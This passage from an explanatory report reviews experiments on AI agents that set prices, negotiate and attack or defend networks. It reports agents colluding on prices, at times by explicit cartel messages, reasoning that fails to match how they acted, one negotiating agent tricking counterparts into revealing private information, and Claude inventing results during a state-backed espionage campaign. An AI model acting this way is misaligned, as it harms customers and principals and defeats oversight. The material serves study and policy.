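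Adding sellers helped customers once there were more than three, but even five agents charged well above the competitive price. Three patient DeepSeek-R1 agents charged $2.00, which is the monopoly price for three products and so the most profitable price for them as a group. Keppo and colleagues report this as 36% above the competitive price. Four agents charged 11% above it and five charged 3% above it, without settling on a common price in 1,000 rounds. These percentages all use the competitive price for two sellers, but that price falls as sellers join. The demand formula puts it at about $1.37 for three sellers, $1.33 for four and $1.31 for five, which raises the percentages to 46%, 23% and 15%.

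Pairing a language model with a Q-learning program did more to keep prices down. The two never settled on a stable price, and by the final round the lower of their prices was only 2% above the competitive level if the Q-learning program had stopped learning, or 8% if it was still learning. The language model tried to hold its price steady to invite cooperation, while the Q-learning program kept jumping from price to price.

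A difference in model size had little effect on final prices. When a 32-billion-parameter agent faced one with 14 billion, prices ended up 21% above the competitive level, almost as high as with two large models, but the agents took more than twice as long to reach that level. In a typical run, the larger model held a fairly steady price until the smaller one learned to follow it. Both were versions of DeepSeek-R1, so the result is weak evidence about models from rival developers.

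How a firm uses a model to set prices can matter as much as which model it chooses. Bichler and colleagues had some agents name a price every round after reading a full record of both sellers' prices. Pairs of these agents kept prices high even though the cheaper seller took every customer. Other agents read only a summary of past results and, every 25 or 50 rounds, chose probabilities that a program used to draw prices. Pairs of these agents moved towards competitive prices. In some mixed pairs, one agent kept returning to a high price and the other learned to charge a little less, so both stayed above cost without settling on a single price.

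In these experiments, the agents' goals and what they could observe affected collusion more than whether they shared a model. Two copies of DeepSeek-R1 colluded much less when one was impatient or couldn't see its rival's prices, while two different sizes of the model colluded nearly as much as two copies did. None of these tests isolates the effect of a shared model by comparing, say, two Claudes with a Claude and a GPT under otherwise identical conditions.

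### Two sellers who ask the same model

There is still a theoretical reason to worry about sellers sharing a model. In *LLM Collusion*, Cao and Hu (2026) consider two sellers who take pricing advice from the same model. The developer later retrains the model on how well its advice worked. The model has some underlying tendency to recommend high prices, and how closely its answers follow that tendency can vary.

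The two shops from earlier show how this can raise prices. Each earned 10 if both prices were high and 4 if both were low. If only one shop set a low price, it earned 18 and the other earned 1. Suppose the model recommends each price half the time, and retraining favours whichever recommendation earned more. If the shops receive their recommendations independently, a high one earns 5.5 on average and a low one earns 11, so retraining pushes prices down. If the shops always receive the same recommendation, a high one earns 10 and a low one earns 4, so retraining pushes prices up. In this example, retraining starts to push prices up once the recommendations match about 74% of the time.

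Cao and Hu prove that their model has a similar threshold for how closely the AI's answers follow its underlying tendency to recommend the high price. Below the threshold, competitive pricing is the only long-run outcome, while above it high prices can also become stable. If the answers are perfectly consistent, the AI ends up recommending the high price to everyone unless it started with no tendency to do so. Retraining rarely, on large batches of results, makes collusion more predictable because it averages out the chance variation that might restore competition.

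This is awkward for businesses, because they usually want software to give consistent answers. The process in the theory also differs from the one in the experiments. Fish and colleagues kept their agents' conversations out of the training of the models they used, so the agents colluded without any feedback through retraining. The theory therefore describes an additional way for prices to rise, which these experiments neither confirm nor refute. It applies only if a developer retrains its model on sellers' results, and the danger should shrink if competing sellers use different models.

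### Agents that can talk to each other

Agents can collude with much less guesswork when they can exchange messages. In the simulated auctions of *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, three sellers and three buyers traded for eight rounds. Each agent had instructions to maximise its own total profit and could send private messages. No one suggested using the messages to coordinate, but sellers used them to agree on minimum prices and take turns making the best sales. This is open collusion, which competition law generally treats much more harshly than tacit collusion.

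The models differed widely. Another AI model, OpenAI's o3, read the records and scored each agent's conduct from 0 to 10 for evidence of illegal coordination. Grok 4 scored 7 or more in 75% of games and DeepSeek R1 in 71%, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 4, 23% for GPT-4o and 19% for Grok 3 Beta. Most of the highest-scoring models reason at length before acting, but Grok 3 Mini also did so and scored 7 or more in only 30% of games.

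These percentages are rough because models make mistakes when judging other models, and the judge, o3, was itself one of the 13 models ranked, at 51%. o3 also gave high scores to some private deals between a buyer and a seller, such as the matching offers Claude Opus 4 repeatedly arranged with one buyer. Such deals may unfairly exclude other traders in a sealed auction, but they are quite different from sellers colluding against buyers. The messages quoted from the games are better evidence than the ranking because many of them explicitly propose a minimum price.

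In one game, models from rival developers apparently joined the same cartel. The game appears among the examples for both Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In their messages, both models proposed minimum prices to the other sellers and worked out a schedule of who would charge what. Agents may therefore not need to share a model to collude, at least when they can communicate.

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) found that sellers coordinated more when they could message each other. But in several of its experiments, sellers who coordinated more often earned less overall even though buyers faced higher prices, presumably because the sellers lost sales.

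### Warnings, instructions and vetoes

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), a position paper, tests whether telling pricing agents that they will be monitored lowers their prices. It uses pairs of small DeepSeek-R1 agents with 7 billion parameters, which start close to the competitive price. Without any warning, their prices rose to $1.67 on average, for a profit gain of 0.44. When the agents were told that people would monitor their behaviour, the profit gain was 0.28. With 20 runs for each warning, the margins of error (0.14 and 0.18) are large enough that the difference could be partly chance. Telling the agents that people would monitor only their thoughts left the profit gain at 0.44.

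Telling these small agents not to collude raised the price to $1.90 and lowered the profit gain to 0.19. The agents had become worse at setting prices, so the firms earned less while customers paid more. Adding a definition of a cartel pushed the average price above $2. A regulator who looked only at profits would have missed the harm to customers. The same kind of instruction worked better on GPT-5.4, so the failure probably has more to do with the small model than with the approach.

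Instructions to avoid collusion worked much better when Keppo and colleagues tested them with GPT-5-mini. When two patient agents had these instructions, the price fell from $2.31 to $1.04, just above cost and far below the competitive price. Customers did very well, but the firms made almost no profit. Few firms would volunteer to give their agents such instructions, and an outside authority would struggle to check what a firm had told its agent.

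Stronger oversight acts while the agents are setting prices. In *Oversight is Not Compliance*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Anto and Vazquez tested three forms of this oversight on three models. A regulator could only log the prices, ask an agent to revise a price once, or veto the price. The veto brought Claude Sonnet 4 to the competitive price. Asking for a revision worked best on DeepSeek-Chat V3 and pushed its prices below the competitive level. GPT-5.4 mini stayed above that level under all three.

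The agents' notes suggest that they understood the regulator differently. GPT-5.4 mini treated the limit as a ceiling and priced just below it, while DeepSeek-Chat V3 treated it as a target and cut its price more than necessary. Claude wrote about the lower price as though it had found that price in the market. A rule that works for one model may therefore have little effect on another, so a regulator would have to test each model separately.

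An inspector can learn something from an agent's reasoning but should also look at its prices, because the reasoning is not dependable on its own. Anto and Vazquez compared the agents' private notes, their public explanations and a simple form on which they had to declare what they were doing. The form was the clearest, but none of the three reliably showed how an agent was treating the rule. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, studied the chain of thought of nine models and found no simple link between how honest a model's reasoning was and how competitively it priced. The model that colluded most reported its cooperative intent accurately, but its stated reasoning did not match how it arrived at its prices. The model whose stated reasoning matched best still charged more than the competitive price.

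### Loyal agents and their customers

In all of these markets, the agents worked for rival firms and had no shared reward. But their interests were only partly opposed, since both firms gain when both charge more. An agent that faithfully pursues its own firm's long-run profit can therefore arrive at a high price without being misaligned or loyal to other AI systems. Training agents to serve their principals better would not protect customers, who are not the principals, and might leave them worse off if it made the agents more skilled at raising profits.

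Some of the agents were not especially good at making money for their firms. At GPT-5-mini's average price of $2.31, the demand formula gives each firm about $24 a round, barely more than the $22.30 it would make under competition. The patient and impatient agents together averaged about $2.00, which would earn each firm roughly $33 if both charged that price, so they probably earned more despite cooperating less. Two impatient agents, selling at $1.05, would each make about $2 a round, roughly a tenth of the competitive profit. The models respond strongly to instructions, sometimes in ways that suit nobody, so describing them as shrewd profit-seekers is too simple.

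The experiments show that agents can raise prices without being asked to, and whether they could was a serious question a few years ago. But the experiments are a poor guide to how much prices would rise in a particular real market. The same test produced an increase of 22% with one model and 57% with another, and in several experiments a sentence or two in the prompt made a large difference. The simulated markets are also very simple. Costs never change, new firms never enter, and customers are represented by a formula that doesn't allow for shopping around or bargaining.

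Some of these simplifications, such as the small number of sellers and the exact record of a rival's prices, make collusion easier. The position paper argues that others make it harder because they leave out conditions that help firms coordinate. Real competitors often know each other for years and face predictable seasons. That is plausible for petrol stations or landlords, but less so for a shop with hundreds of online rivals. In some commercial systems, a person approves each price change an agent proposes. This should catch an absurd price, but a manager whose profits are rising has little reason to reject a high price.

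## Trials of AI agents that negotiate for different people

Bargaining between a buyer's agent and a seller's agent is a good place to look for agents that favour each other over the people they act for. If one agent goes easy on the other, its own principal gets a worse deal. When two rival sellers' agents keep prices high, both firms gain at their customers' expense, so the agents may still be serving their firms.

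An easygoing agent may still serve its user well, depending on what is being negotiated. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $80 for a chair and the seller would take anything above $50. Any price in between leaves both better off than no sale, so they are negotiating over how to divide $30. A buyer's agent that mentions the $80 limit out of friendliness could easily give most of that $30 to the seller.

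Suppose a landlord and a tenant have to settle both the rent and the moving date. Moving in two weeks early is worth $300 to the tenant and costs the landlord $100. If they choose the early date and add $200 to the first month's rent, each is $100 better off. They will probably find this deal only if each learns what the other cares about, so openness is useful here, even though it costs the chair's buyer money. Negotiation researchers call the chair sale distributive bargaining, because the parties divide a fixed sum, and the rental integrative bargaining, because they can increase the sum. Friendliness can help even in the chair sale if it keeps the talks going, since both sides lose when talks collapse.

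### The same market, four times over

In Project Deal, Anthropic gave 69 employees a budget of $100 each and had AI agents trade on their behalf. The agents struck 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. The employees then met and exchanged the goods.

Anthropic ran three other markets alongside the real one, with the same people and belongings, and did not reveal which was real until the end. In the real market and one other, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the remaining two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Because Anthropic assigned the models at random in those two markets, it could separate the effect of the model from the effect of having better things to sell.

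People with Opus made about two more deals each than people with Haiku, a large difference given that the average in the real market was between five and six. For the same item, an Opus seller also received $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Moving the stronger model from the buyer's side to the seller's would therefore raise the price by about $5, when the average price was about $20. The bike that Opus sold for $65 fetched $38 when Haiku sold it to the same person. These estimates use completed sales only, so they may be too high if Opus was also better at finding promising trades.

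The participants hardly noticed the difference between Opus and Haiku. They rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning fair to both sides, and the averages were 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what Opus had got them and 11 preferred what Haiku had when they compared the results, a split that could easily be chance. Anthropic takes this as a warning that people with worse agents might not realise they are losing out. That seems right about prices, because in an ordinary market nobody sees what a better agent would have paid. But these participants did see the alternatives, and some may have cared more about which things they took home than about a few dollars.

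Anthropic ran the trial, paid for it, recruited its own staff as participants and used only its own models. It also charges more for Opus than for Haiku, so it benefits from the finding that better agents get better deals. But researchers elsewhere have found the same with other companies' models.

### The price of a warm welcome

The sale of the ping-pong balls to "a fellow Claude" is the clearest case in which friendliness between agents might have cost the seller money. The buyer's agent offered $3 and mentioned that its owner had allowed it to spend anything under $5, so a seller's agent trying to get the highest price would have asked for $4.99. But a counteroffer might have ended the conversation, in which case the friendliness cost the seller nothing.

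If Claudes were generally soft on one another, it would be much harder to detect. When both agents in a sale are equally gentle, the price should end up roughly where two equally tough agents would have left it, and neither owner loses. The fairness ratings are consistent with both this softness and ordinary competent haggling. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to compare how Claudes treat other Claudes with how they treat agents from another developer, or switch the labels as Cassel and colleagues did in their procurement task. Every agent in Project Deal was a Claude, so the trial offers no such comparison.

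### A tournament of therapists and hard bargainers

A competition at MIT in February 2025 tested the effect of an agent's manner on a much larger scale. Entrants wrote instructions for negotiating agents that all ran on the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, so any consistent advantage had to come from the instructions. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a round-robin design, in which every agent met every other. The 197 agents in the final round bargained over the sale of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. That round and a preliminary one about a used table produced 180,098 negotiations in total.

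In the chair sale, an agent scored the difference between the agreed price and the price its principal could get from a furniture shop, or zero if there was no deal. The rental and job negotiations covered several issues, and an agent could earn up to 3,500 points, or 500 if it walked away. The organisers also scored the total value the two sides created, the number of messages they needed and the impression each agent made on its counterpart.

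Another model, GPT-4.5, rated how strongly each set of instructions emphasised warmth, meaning friendliness and sympathy for the other side's needs. Warm agents reached more deals in every scenario. In the rental and job talks, they also earned more points and created more value in total. But when talks ended in a deal, they won less for themselves, while dominant agents won more.

A made-up example shows how both findings can be true. If a ruthless agent makes $20 per deal but reaches a deal in only half of its negotiations, it averages $10 per negotiation. A warm agent that makes $12 per deal and reaches one in nine out of ten negotiations averages $10.80. Comparing only completed deals also overstates the ruthless agent's performance, because that agent mostly closes deals with partners who give way.

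MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes two entries. "The Art of the Deal" had instructions to use ruthless tactics and disregard fairness, and other agents walked away from it so often that it struggled to win much. "Therapist 2.0" had instructions to build rapport above all, then use what it learned to get as much value as possible out of the deal. It did well both for itself and for the two sides together. It used warmth to serve its principal, so such friendliness in a transcript is not evidence that an agent has changed sides.

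Some agents went well beyond hard bargaining. One tricked its counterparts into revealing private information, and it was among the agents that won the most for themselves. It finished near the bottom for the impression it made, which hurt its overall ranking, though a company that cared only about money might have been happy with it.

The evidence on warmth is limited because people who write warm instructions may also write better ones in other respects. Each negotiation was also separate, so no agent could build a reputation across negotiations or respond to how it had been treated in earlier ones. Jared Curhan, who led the research, told Walsh in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may stay at the table even if it is treated badly. MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy funded the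 research, OpenAI gave access to its model, and the company iDecisionGames supplied the platform.

### Phones, cars and houses

Ordinary shoppers won't spend days refining their agents' instructions. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave every buyer's agent the same short brief, which was to get the lowest price it could within a budget. The sellers' agents had to make as much profit as possible. The products were real electronic devices, motor vehicles and properties. Both agents were given the retail price, but only the seller's agent was given the wholesale cost, which another model had estimated.

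Nine models from three developers played both buyer and seller, against each other and against copies of themselves. They bargained over 50 products, with five budgets for each. The budgets ranged from 20% above the retail price down to 20% below the wholesale cost, where the right response was to walk away.

When DeepSeek-R1, one of the best negotiators, bargained with a copy of itself, the buyer got 6.1% off the retail price. With the much older GPT-3.5 as the buyer, the discount fell to 3.0%, and with GPT-3.5 as the seller it rose to 17.4%. Buyers with the two weakest agents paid roughly 2% more than buyers in the evenly matched sales, which would be $10,000 on a $500,000 house. Sellers with weak agents lost more, receiving between 7% and 14% less.

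Zhu and colleagues describe the sellers' loss as lost profit, but their figures compare sale prices, so the percentage loss of profit is larger. If a seller's costs are 80% of the usual price, selling for 14% less cuts its profit by 70%. The average sale in this comparison was about $1.4 million, so the most expensive houses largely determined the result, and it is weak evidence about phones.

The agents also broke their instructions in ways that had little to do with their opponents' skill. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, exceeded its budget in 11.8% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 6.3%, while the other models stayed below 5%. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) describes a sale in which a buyer had $500 to spend on an iPhone that normally cost $1,000, and the agent paid $900. Weak agents acting for sellers sometimes sold below cost. Other agents kept haggling until the 30-round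 limit, long after the seller had named its lowest price.

Some buyers' agents paid more than the retail price. This often happened after the seller asked about the budget and the buyer's agent disclosed it, despite instructions not to do so unless necessary. The seller then raised its price towards that figure, and the buyer's agent accepted. The Claude selling the ping-pong balls had a similar opportunity but did not use it.

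Buyers' agents with more money also settled for smaller discounts, with a gap of nearly 9 percentage points between the largest and smallest. This is partly because a buyer that can afford only 80% of the retail price has to get at least 20% off or go without. But Zhu and colleagues also saw agents with large budgets accept the first affordable offer instead of asking for a better one. These agents served their buyers badly, probably because they treated any price within budget as good enough rather than because they were colluding with the sellers.

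The researchers came from several universities and Google DeepMind. They thanked Project Liberty, which campaigns for people to control their own data online, for its funding. One of the researchers, Jiaxin Pei, told Stanford HAI that shoppers should perhaps use AI agents only to search for information.

### Newer models

Models have improved greatly since those trials, so some of the crudest failures may be rarer now. Unequal ability between agents still leads to worse outcomes. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 against its smaller GPT-5-mini in simulated supply-chain deals.

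| Seller | Buyer | Seller's profit | Buyer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5-mini | $931 | $562 |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.2 | $680 | $824 |

Total profit is close to $1,500 in both rows, so the stronger agent gained mostly by taking a larger share rather than by making the deal more valuable. GPT-5.2 earned about 40% more than GPT-5-mini, averaged over the two roles.

Paying for a developer's best model doesn't guarantee an even match either. As sellers, GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro won money from their counterparts, while Alibaba's Qwen3-Max lost money. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro took 4.1 to 4.7 rounds to reach agreement with Qwen3-Max, while deals in which Qwen3-Max was the seller took 2.2 to 2.4. Qwen3-Max may have conceded too quickly, although holding out can also hurt a principal who needs the goods soon.

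Better bargaining can't help much if an agent doesn't know what the person it represents wants. In Project Deal, one agent bought an employee the same snowboard he already owned. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away, chatted with Claude for about five minutes about their reading, and sent an agent to trade for something they would enjoy. When participants and their agents separately ranked ten books, they agreed on the order of 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for random guessing. The agents traded well with the information they had, but Anthropic found that the market fell short mainly because they lacked information about the people they represented.

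### Whose side the agents took

In these trials, the agents mostly pursued their principals' opposed interests, though often clumsily. The best evidence is that stronger agents got better prices from weaker ones from the same developer: Opus from Haiku, GPT-5.2 from GPT-5-mini, and larger Qwen models from smaller ones. If sharing a developer makes agents gentler with each other, the effect was too small to cancel the difference in ability. Sharing a model did not prevent conflict in the MIT competition either, where copies of GPT-4o-mini walked away from negotiations with one another. Agents may still bargain slightly harder with unrelated models. None of the trials gave the two sides a shared reward, so they provide no evidence about its effect.

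It is less certain how much people can control the agents that negotiate for them. In Project Swap, Anthropic re-ran its trading floors dozens of times with different models and instructions, and again found, as in Project Deal, that the choice of model matters more than the instructions. But *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) summarises work by Imas and colleagues in which people wrote their own prompts, and results varied more between the agents than between humans negotiating directly. Prompts also had large effects in the MIT competition. These findings may conflict less than they seem to, because the MIT entrants were competing for prizes and had time to test their wording, while Project Deal's participants gave a few preferences in an interview of less than ten minutes. A casual request to bargain hard may have little effect even if a carefully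 designed strategy has a large one.

If people do gain that control, they may use it to make their agents tougher. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) draw on the economist Thomas Schelling's idea that people can gain by sending a negotiator who is less desperate for a deal than they are. They warn of a race to the bottom if everyone does so. Suppose two soft agents split $100 evenly, but when a tough agent meets a soft one, the tough agent gets $70 and the soft one $30. Two tough agents also split the money evenly but reach a deal only 70% of the time, so each averages $35. Each principal earns more by sending a tough agent, whatever the other side sends, but if both do, each earns less than the $50 they would have got with soft agents. There is some reason for optimism, because ruthless agents in the MIT competition lost so many deals that toughness often gave them no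 advantage. However, a future agent might learn to be exactly as tough as its counterpart will tolerate.

The developer also influences how hard an agent bargains. *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Anthropic is consulting law firms about how they defend a client without crushing the other side. Lawyers sometimes hold back to meet professional standards, but a law firm would not normally represent both parties to a sale, as an AI developer's agents easily could. If those agents all held back equally, few people would have grounds to complain, though a customer who paid for a determined negotiator might.

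The clearest harm in these trials came from unequal ability, which preventing collusion would not reduce. Even an entirely loyal agent can cost its principal money on every purchase if it is weaker, and the people who can least afford a better agent would lose the most. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses two proposed remedies: a basic level of service for everyone, and credentials that would let an agent deal only with others of similar ability. It says an easy solution is unlikely, but notes that agents could also reduce the power that online platforms now have over their users. Credentials would require an accurate test of bargaining ability, and buying and selling might need separate tests. In Zhu and colleagues' trial, changing the seller's model changed the discount by up to 14.9 percentage points against a GPT-3.5 buyer, while changing the buyer's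 model changed it by only 2.6 points against a GPT-3.5 seller.

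## AI attackers against AI defenders: contests and field reports

AI agents should have less reason to go easy on each other in security than in trade, because an attacker's gain is nearly always the defender's loss, while a buyer and a seller can both gain from a deal. The quality of the AI on each side also matters more in security, since a weak agent may cost a shopper a few dollars but could cause a hospital to lose its patient records.

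### One way in, many flaws to repair

Most software contains mistakes, and some of them let an outsider read private data or take control of a machine. An attacker needs only one such flaw, while a defender has to protect every program and machine. According to the National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), an expert consultation meant to inform US policymakers, this imbalance has historically favoured attackers. If a company's systems contain 100 serious flaws and its staff have a 99% chance of fixing each one, the chance that they fix them all is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

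A model that can find flaws in a program is as useful to a criminal as to the company that wrote the program. After finding a flaw, an attacker has to turn it into a working attack, while a defender has to confirm that the flaw is real, write a patch (an update that fixes it), check that the patch breaks nothing else and get everyone who uses the software to install it. The National Academies expect AI to speed up the attacker's steps more, because the defender's steps require coordination between teams and care to avoid side effects.

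How quickly each side works therefore matters a great deal. If attackers need 30 days to exploit a newly published flaw and a company needs 14 days to install the patch, the company is safe with 16 days to spare. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day and the company's to seven, both sides are faster, but the company is exposed for six days.

*BlueSTAR* (2026), a proposal for automated defence, cites an average of 29 minutes between an intruder's first access to a network and its move to a second machine. The fastest took 27 seconds. Defenders have long automated intrusion detection and many routine responses, but people still make the larger decisions, such as whether to disconnect a server that customers are using, and they may take longer than 29 minutes to agree.

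Cost may also favour attackers. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), argues that the strongest AI capabilities increasingly require a lot of computing power, so defenders may be unable to afford them everywhere. If a thorough check of one program costs $1,000, a company with 5,000 programs has to spend $5 million to check them all, while an attacker can pick five and spend $5,000. But defenders can share the expense, since one check and one patch can protect a thousand companies that use the same program. The checks may also be cheap. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, put the average cost at about $152 per task in a 2025 contest for AI systems that find and fix flaws.

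Finally, a side with a better model can find flaws that the other side doesn't know about. Defenders can fix these flaws if they get the model before attackers have a comparable one, but attackers who get it first can exploit them before any patch exists.

### Machines against machines

DARPA held the first tournament between automated hacking systems in August 2016, with seven teams competing for nearly $4 million. DARPA's *"Mayhem" Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016) describes the format. The systems received software that nobody had analysed before, with flaws hidden in it. For almost ten hours, each system had to find flaws, patch its own copy and show that it could exploit its opponents' copies, without help from the team that had built it.

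The organisers used availability, meaning how well a system kept its software running, as a multiplier in the score, so that systems would not be rewarded for achieving perfect security by switching everything off. A system that blocked every attack but kept its software running only half the time would have lost roughly half its points.

*Communications of the ACM* reported that the winner, Mayhem, scored 270,042 points to 262,036 for the runner-up, Xandra, despite an availability crisis midway through the game. Nguyen-Tuong, Melski and colleagues report in *Xandra* that their system came first at preventing attacks and second at keeping services running. Mayhem presumably made up the difference by finding flaws in its opponents' software. Mayhem then entered a tournament against some of the best human hackers and finished last of 15.

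The 2016 systems predated today's language models, and each came from a different team. For *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) ran 23 matches between two teams of agents, all based on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4. Each team had to protect a machine identical to its opponent's, with the same flaws. One agent defended it and another attacked the opposing machine. The defender had full control of its machine, while the attacker started with only an address. Matches lasted 15 minutes, and teams lost points when their services went down.

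With two teams in each match, there were 46 attempts at attack and 46 at defence.

| Result | Attempts that succeeded | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker got into the opposing machine | 13 | 28.3% |
| Defender fixed at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Defender fixed a flaw and kept all services running | 11 | 23.9% |
| Defender did both and no intruder got in | 7 | 15.2% |

Defenders look much stronger than attackers in the first two rows, and the difference is statistically significant. Their lead disappears once they also have to keep services running. Some defenders broke their own machines by changing settings unrelated to the flaw. Of the 23 matches, 12 were draws, and only three of the other 11 were decided by an attacker capturing a protected file.

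The data are too thin to establish Balassone and colleagues' conclusion that attack and defence are close to parity under realistic conditions. The attackers' success rate was 13 percentage points higher than the rate for complete defence, with a margin of error running from a 4-point lead for defenders to a 30-point lead for attackers. The two rates also measure different things, since a defender can fix one flaw while an attacker gets in through another. In six matches, no attacker got in even though no defender found a flaw.

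The short time limit probably hurt attackers more, because a break-in takes several steps. People also had to steer some agents when they got stuck. Much of the research came from Alias Robotics, which makes the software that ran the agents, and the paper urges defenders to adopt such tools.

The same group, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), ran longer and larger contests in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*. Claude Opus 4.6 attacked simulated networks, first with no defender and then against an AI defender that knew the network and had administrative control. On a network of 30 machines, the attacker captured 20 of 30 targets with no defender and none when defenders covered every machine. But the defenders achieved this by making every server unreachable, which would have scored very badly under the 2016 system and been unacceptable to a real company's customers.

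Defence was cheap in these trials. Thirty Claude agents, each guarding one machine, cost $63 in total, while a single Claude agent with control of the whole network stopped the attacker just as completely for $1.31. This weakens the argument that defenders can't afford to protect everything, at least for flaws that people already know how to fix. Searching for unknown flaws in large programs is likely to cost far more.

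### An espionage campaign run largely by AI

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation that used Claude Code against about 30 organisations. The targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group and confirms a handful of break-ins.

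Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, such as moving from searching a network to attacking it. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours, and an operator then reviewed the results for two to ten minutes. Because the operators had misled Claude about the purpose of the work, the campaign shows much more about what a model can do for an attacker than about what it would do knowingly.

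The agents also made mistakes that slowed the attackers. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented results, including passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its claims. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Models have improved a good deal since then. *BlueSTAR* lists the 2026 breach of Hugging Face, in which agents acted without a human attacker, as an intrusion that AI carried out from start to finish.

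Both sides used Claude in the 2025 case. Anthropic's investigators used it extensively to analyse the data they collected during the ten days they spent tracing the campaign, banning accounts and warning the targets. Unlike most defenders, they could see the attackers' requests to the model, because the attackers were using Anthropic's own service. A group running an openly available model on its own computers would have left no such record with the developer.

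Some security researchers doubted the report because it gave so few technical details. Anthropic also sells the model whose abilities the report describes. Even so, the report includes failures that a pure advertisement would probably have left out.

### Giving defenders the best model first

Seven months after detecting the campaign, Anthropic had a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it considered too dangerous for general release. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in April that the model could outperform all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

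Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It promised up to $100 million in free use. After the free period, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic also donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. Anyone can read and reuse open-source code, and volunteers maintain much of it.

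The aim was to let defenders find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model, but defenders found flaws much faster than they could fix them. Anthropic's May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and its partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their first weeks. Anthropic had separately told open-source maintainers about an estimated 530 serious flaws, and the maintainers had patched 75 of them, or 14%. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to write patches.

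The 14% makes the problem look somewhat worse than it was. Many of the reports were recent, maintainers usually have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and Anthropic may have missed patches released quietly. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. Companies repairing their own code moved faster and used another Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

People also have to check what the model finds. Security firms and Anthropic staff examined 1,752 reported flaws in open-source software that Mythos Preview had rated as serious. They confirmed that 91% were real, but only 62% were both real and serious. That is an impressive record for an automated search, but a maintainer who trusted every rating would treat more than a third of the reports as more urgent than they were.

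If a model finds 50 flaws a week and maintainers can patch 20, the backlog grows by 30 every week, and a model that finds more flaws makes it grow faster. An unpatched flaw that only a defender knows about is no more dangerous than before until attackers get a model that can find it too. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026), Anthropic expected many other developers to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. It added about 150 organisations to the programme, many in power, water and healthcare, and said it would shift its support from finding flaws towards fixing them.

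In October, Anthropic opened three levels of access to qualifying security professionals, which also cover newer models. Restricting access also has drawbacks. A small company that depends on software outside the programme gets no direct help, and a private developer decides whose systems to protect first. The National Academies think that controlling access to leading models can gain time but is unlikely to last, because similar capabilities will spread through other developers and openly available models. They expect long-term security to depend more on making systems resilient.

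### When the repair causes the fault

Defenders who respond by patching faster risk causing new faults. In November 2026, failures hit Microsoft's email services, JPMorgan Chase's payments, Apple's App Store and a classified network at the US National Security Agency (NSA). The intelligence director, Jay Clayton, blamed the NSA failure on patches for the PHP flaws, after which some systems did not restart as expected. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press article, reports his explanation and a more general warning about this risk in the race to patch flaws found with AI.

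The other failures have a weaker connection to AI. The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were linked or that an attack had caused them. Microsoft traced its outage partly to a defect in a network fix it had begun installing over the summer, and said AI was not the cause. It did not say what the fix was for.

Microsoft addressed more than 1,200 flaws that November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to figures from the security firm Qualys in The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). Emergency patches often go into essential systems within hours, without full testing. If each fix had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing an outage, the chance of at least one outage in a month would be about 6% with 60 fixes and about 70% with 1,200.

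A company could reduce that risk by patching the most dangerous flaws first and testing the rest properly. The security firm VulnCheck counted 100,000 publicly disclosed flaws in 2026 and knew of 1,363 that attackers had exploited. That is only 1.4%, although some attacks go unnoticed and patches probably prevented others. Predicting which flaws attackers will exploit is difficult, and AI may make it harder by letting them exploit flaws that used to take too much effort.

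The defenders in Balassone's contest also had to choose between fixing a flaw and keeping services running. A bad fix lost them points in the contest, and at a bank it can stop customers from paying their bills. An attacker doesn't have this worry, because accidentally breaking the target may suit it.

### Who gains from automation

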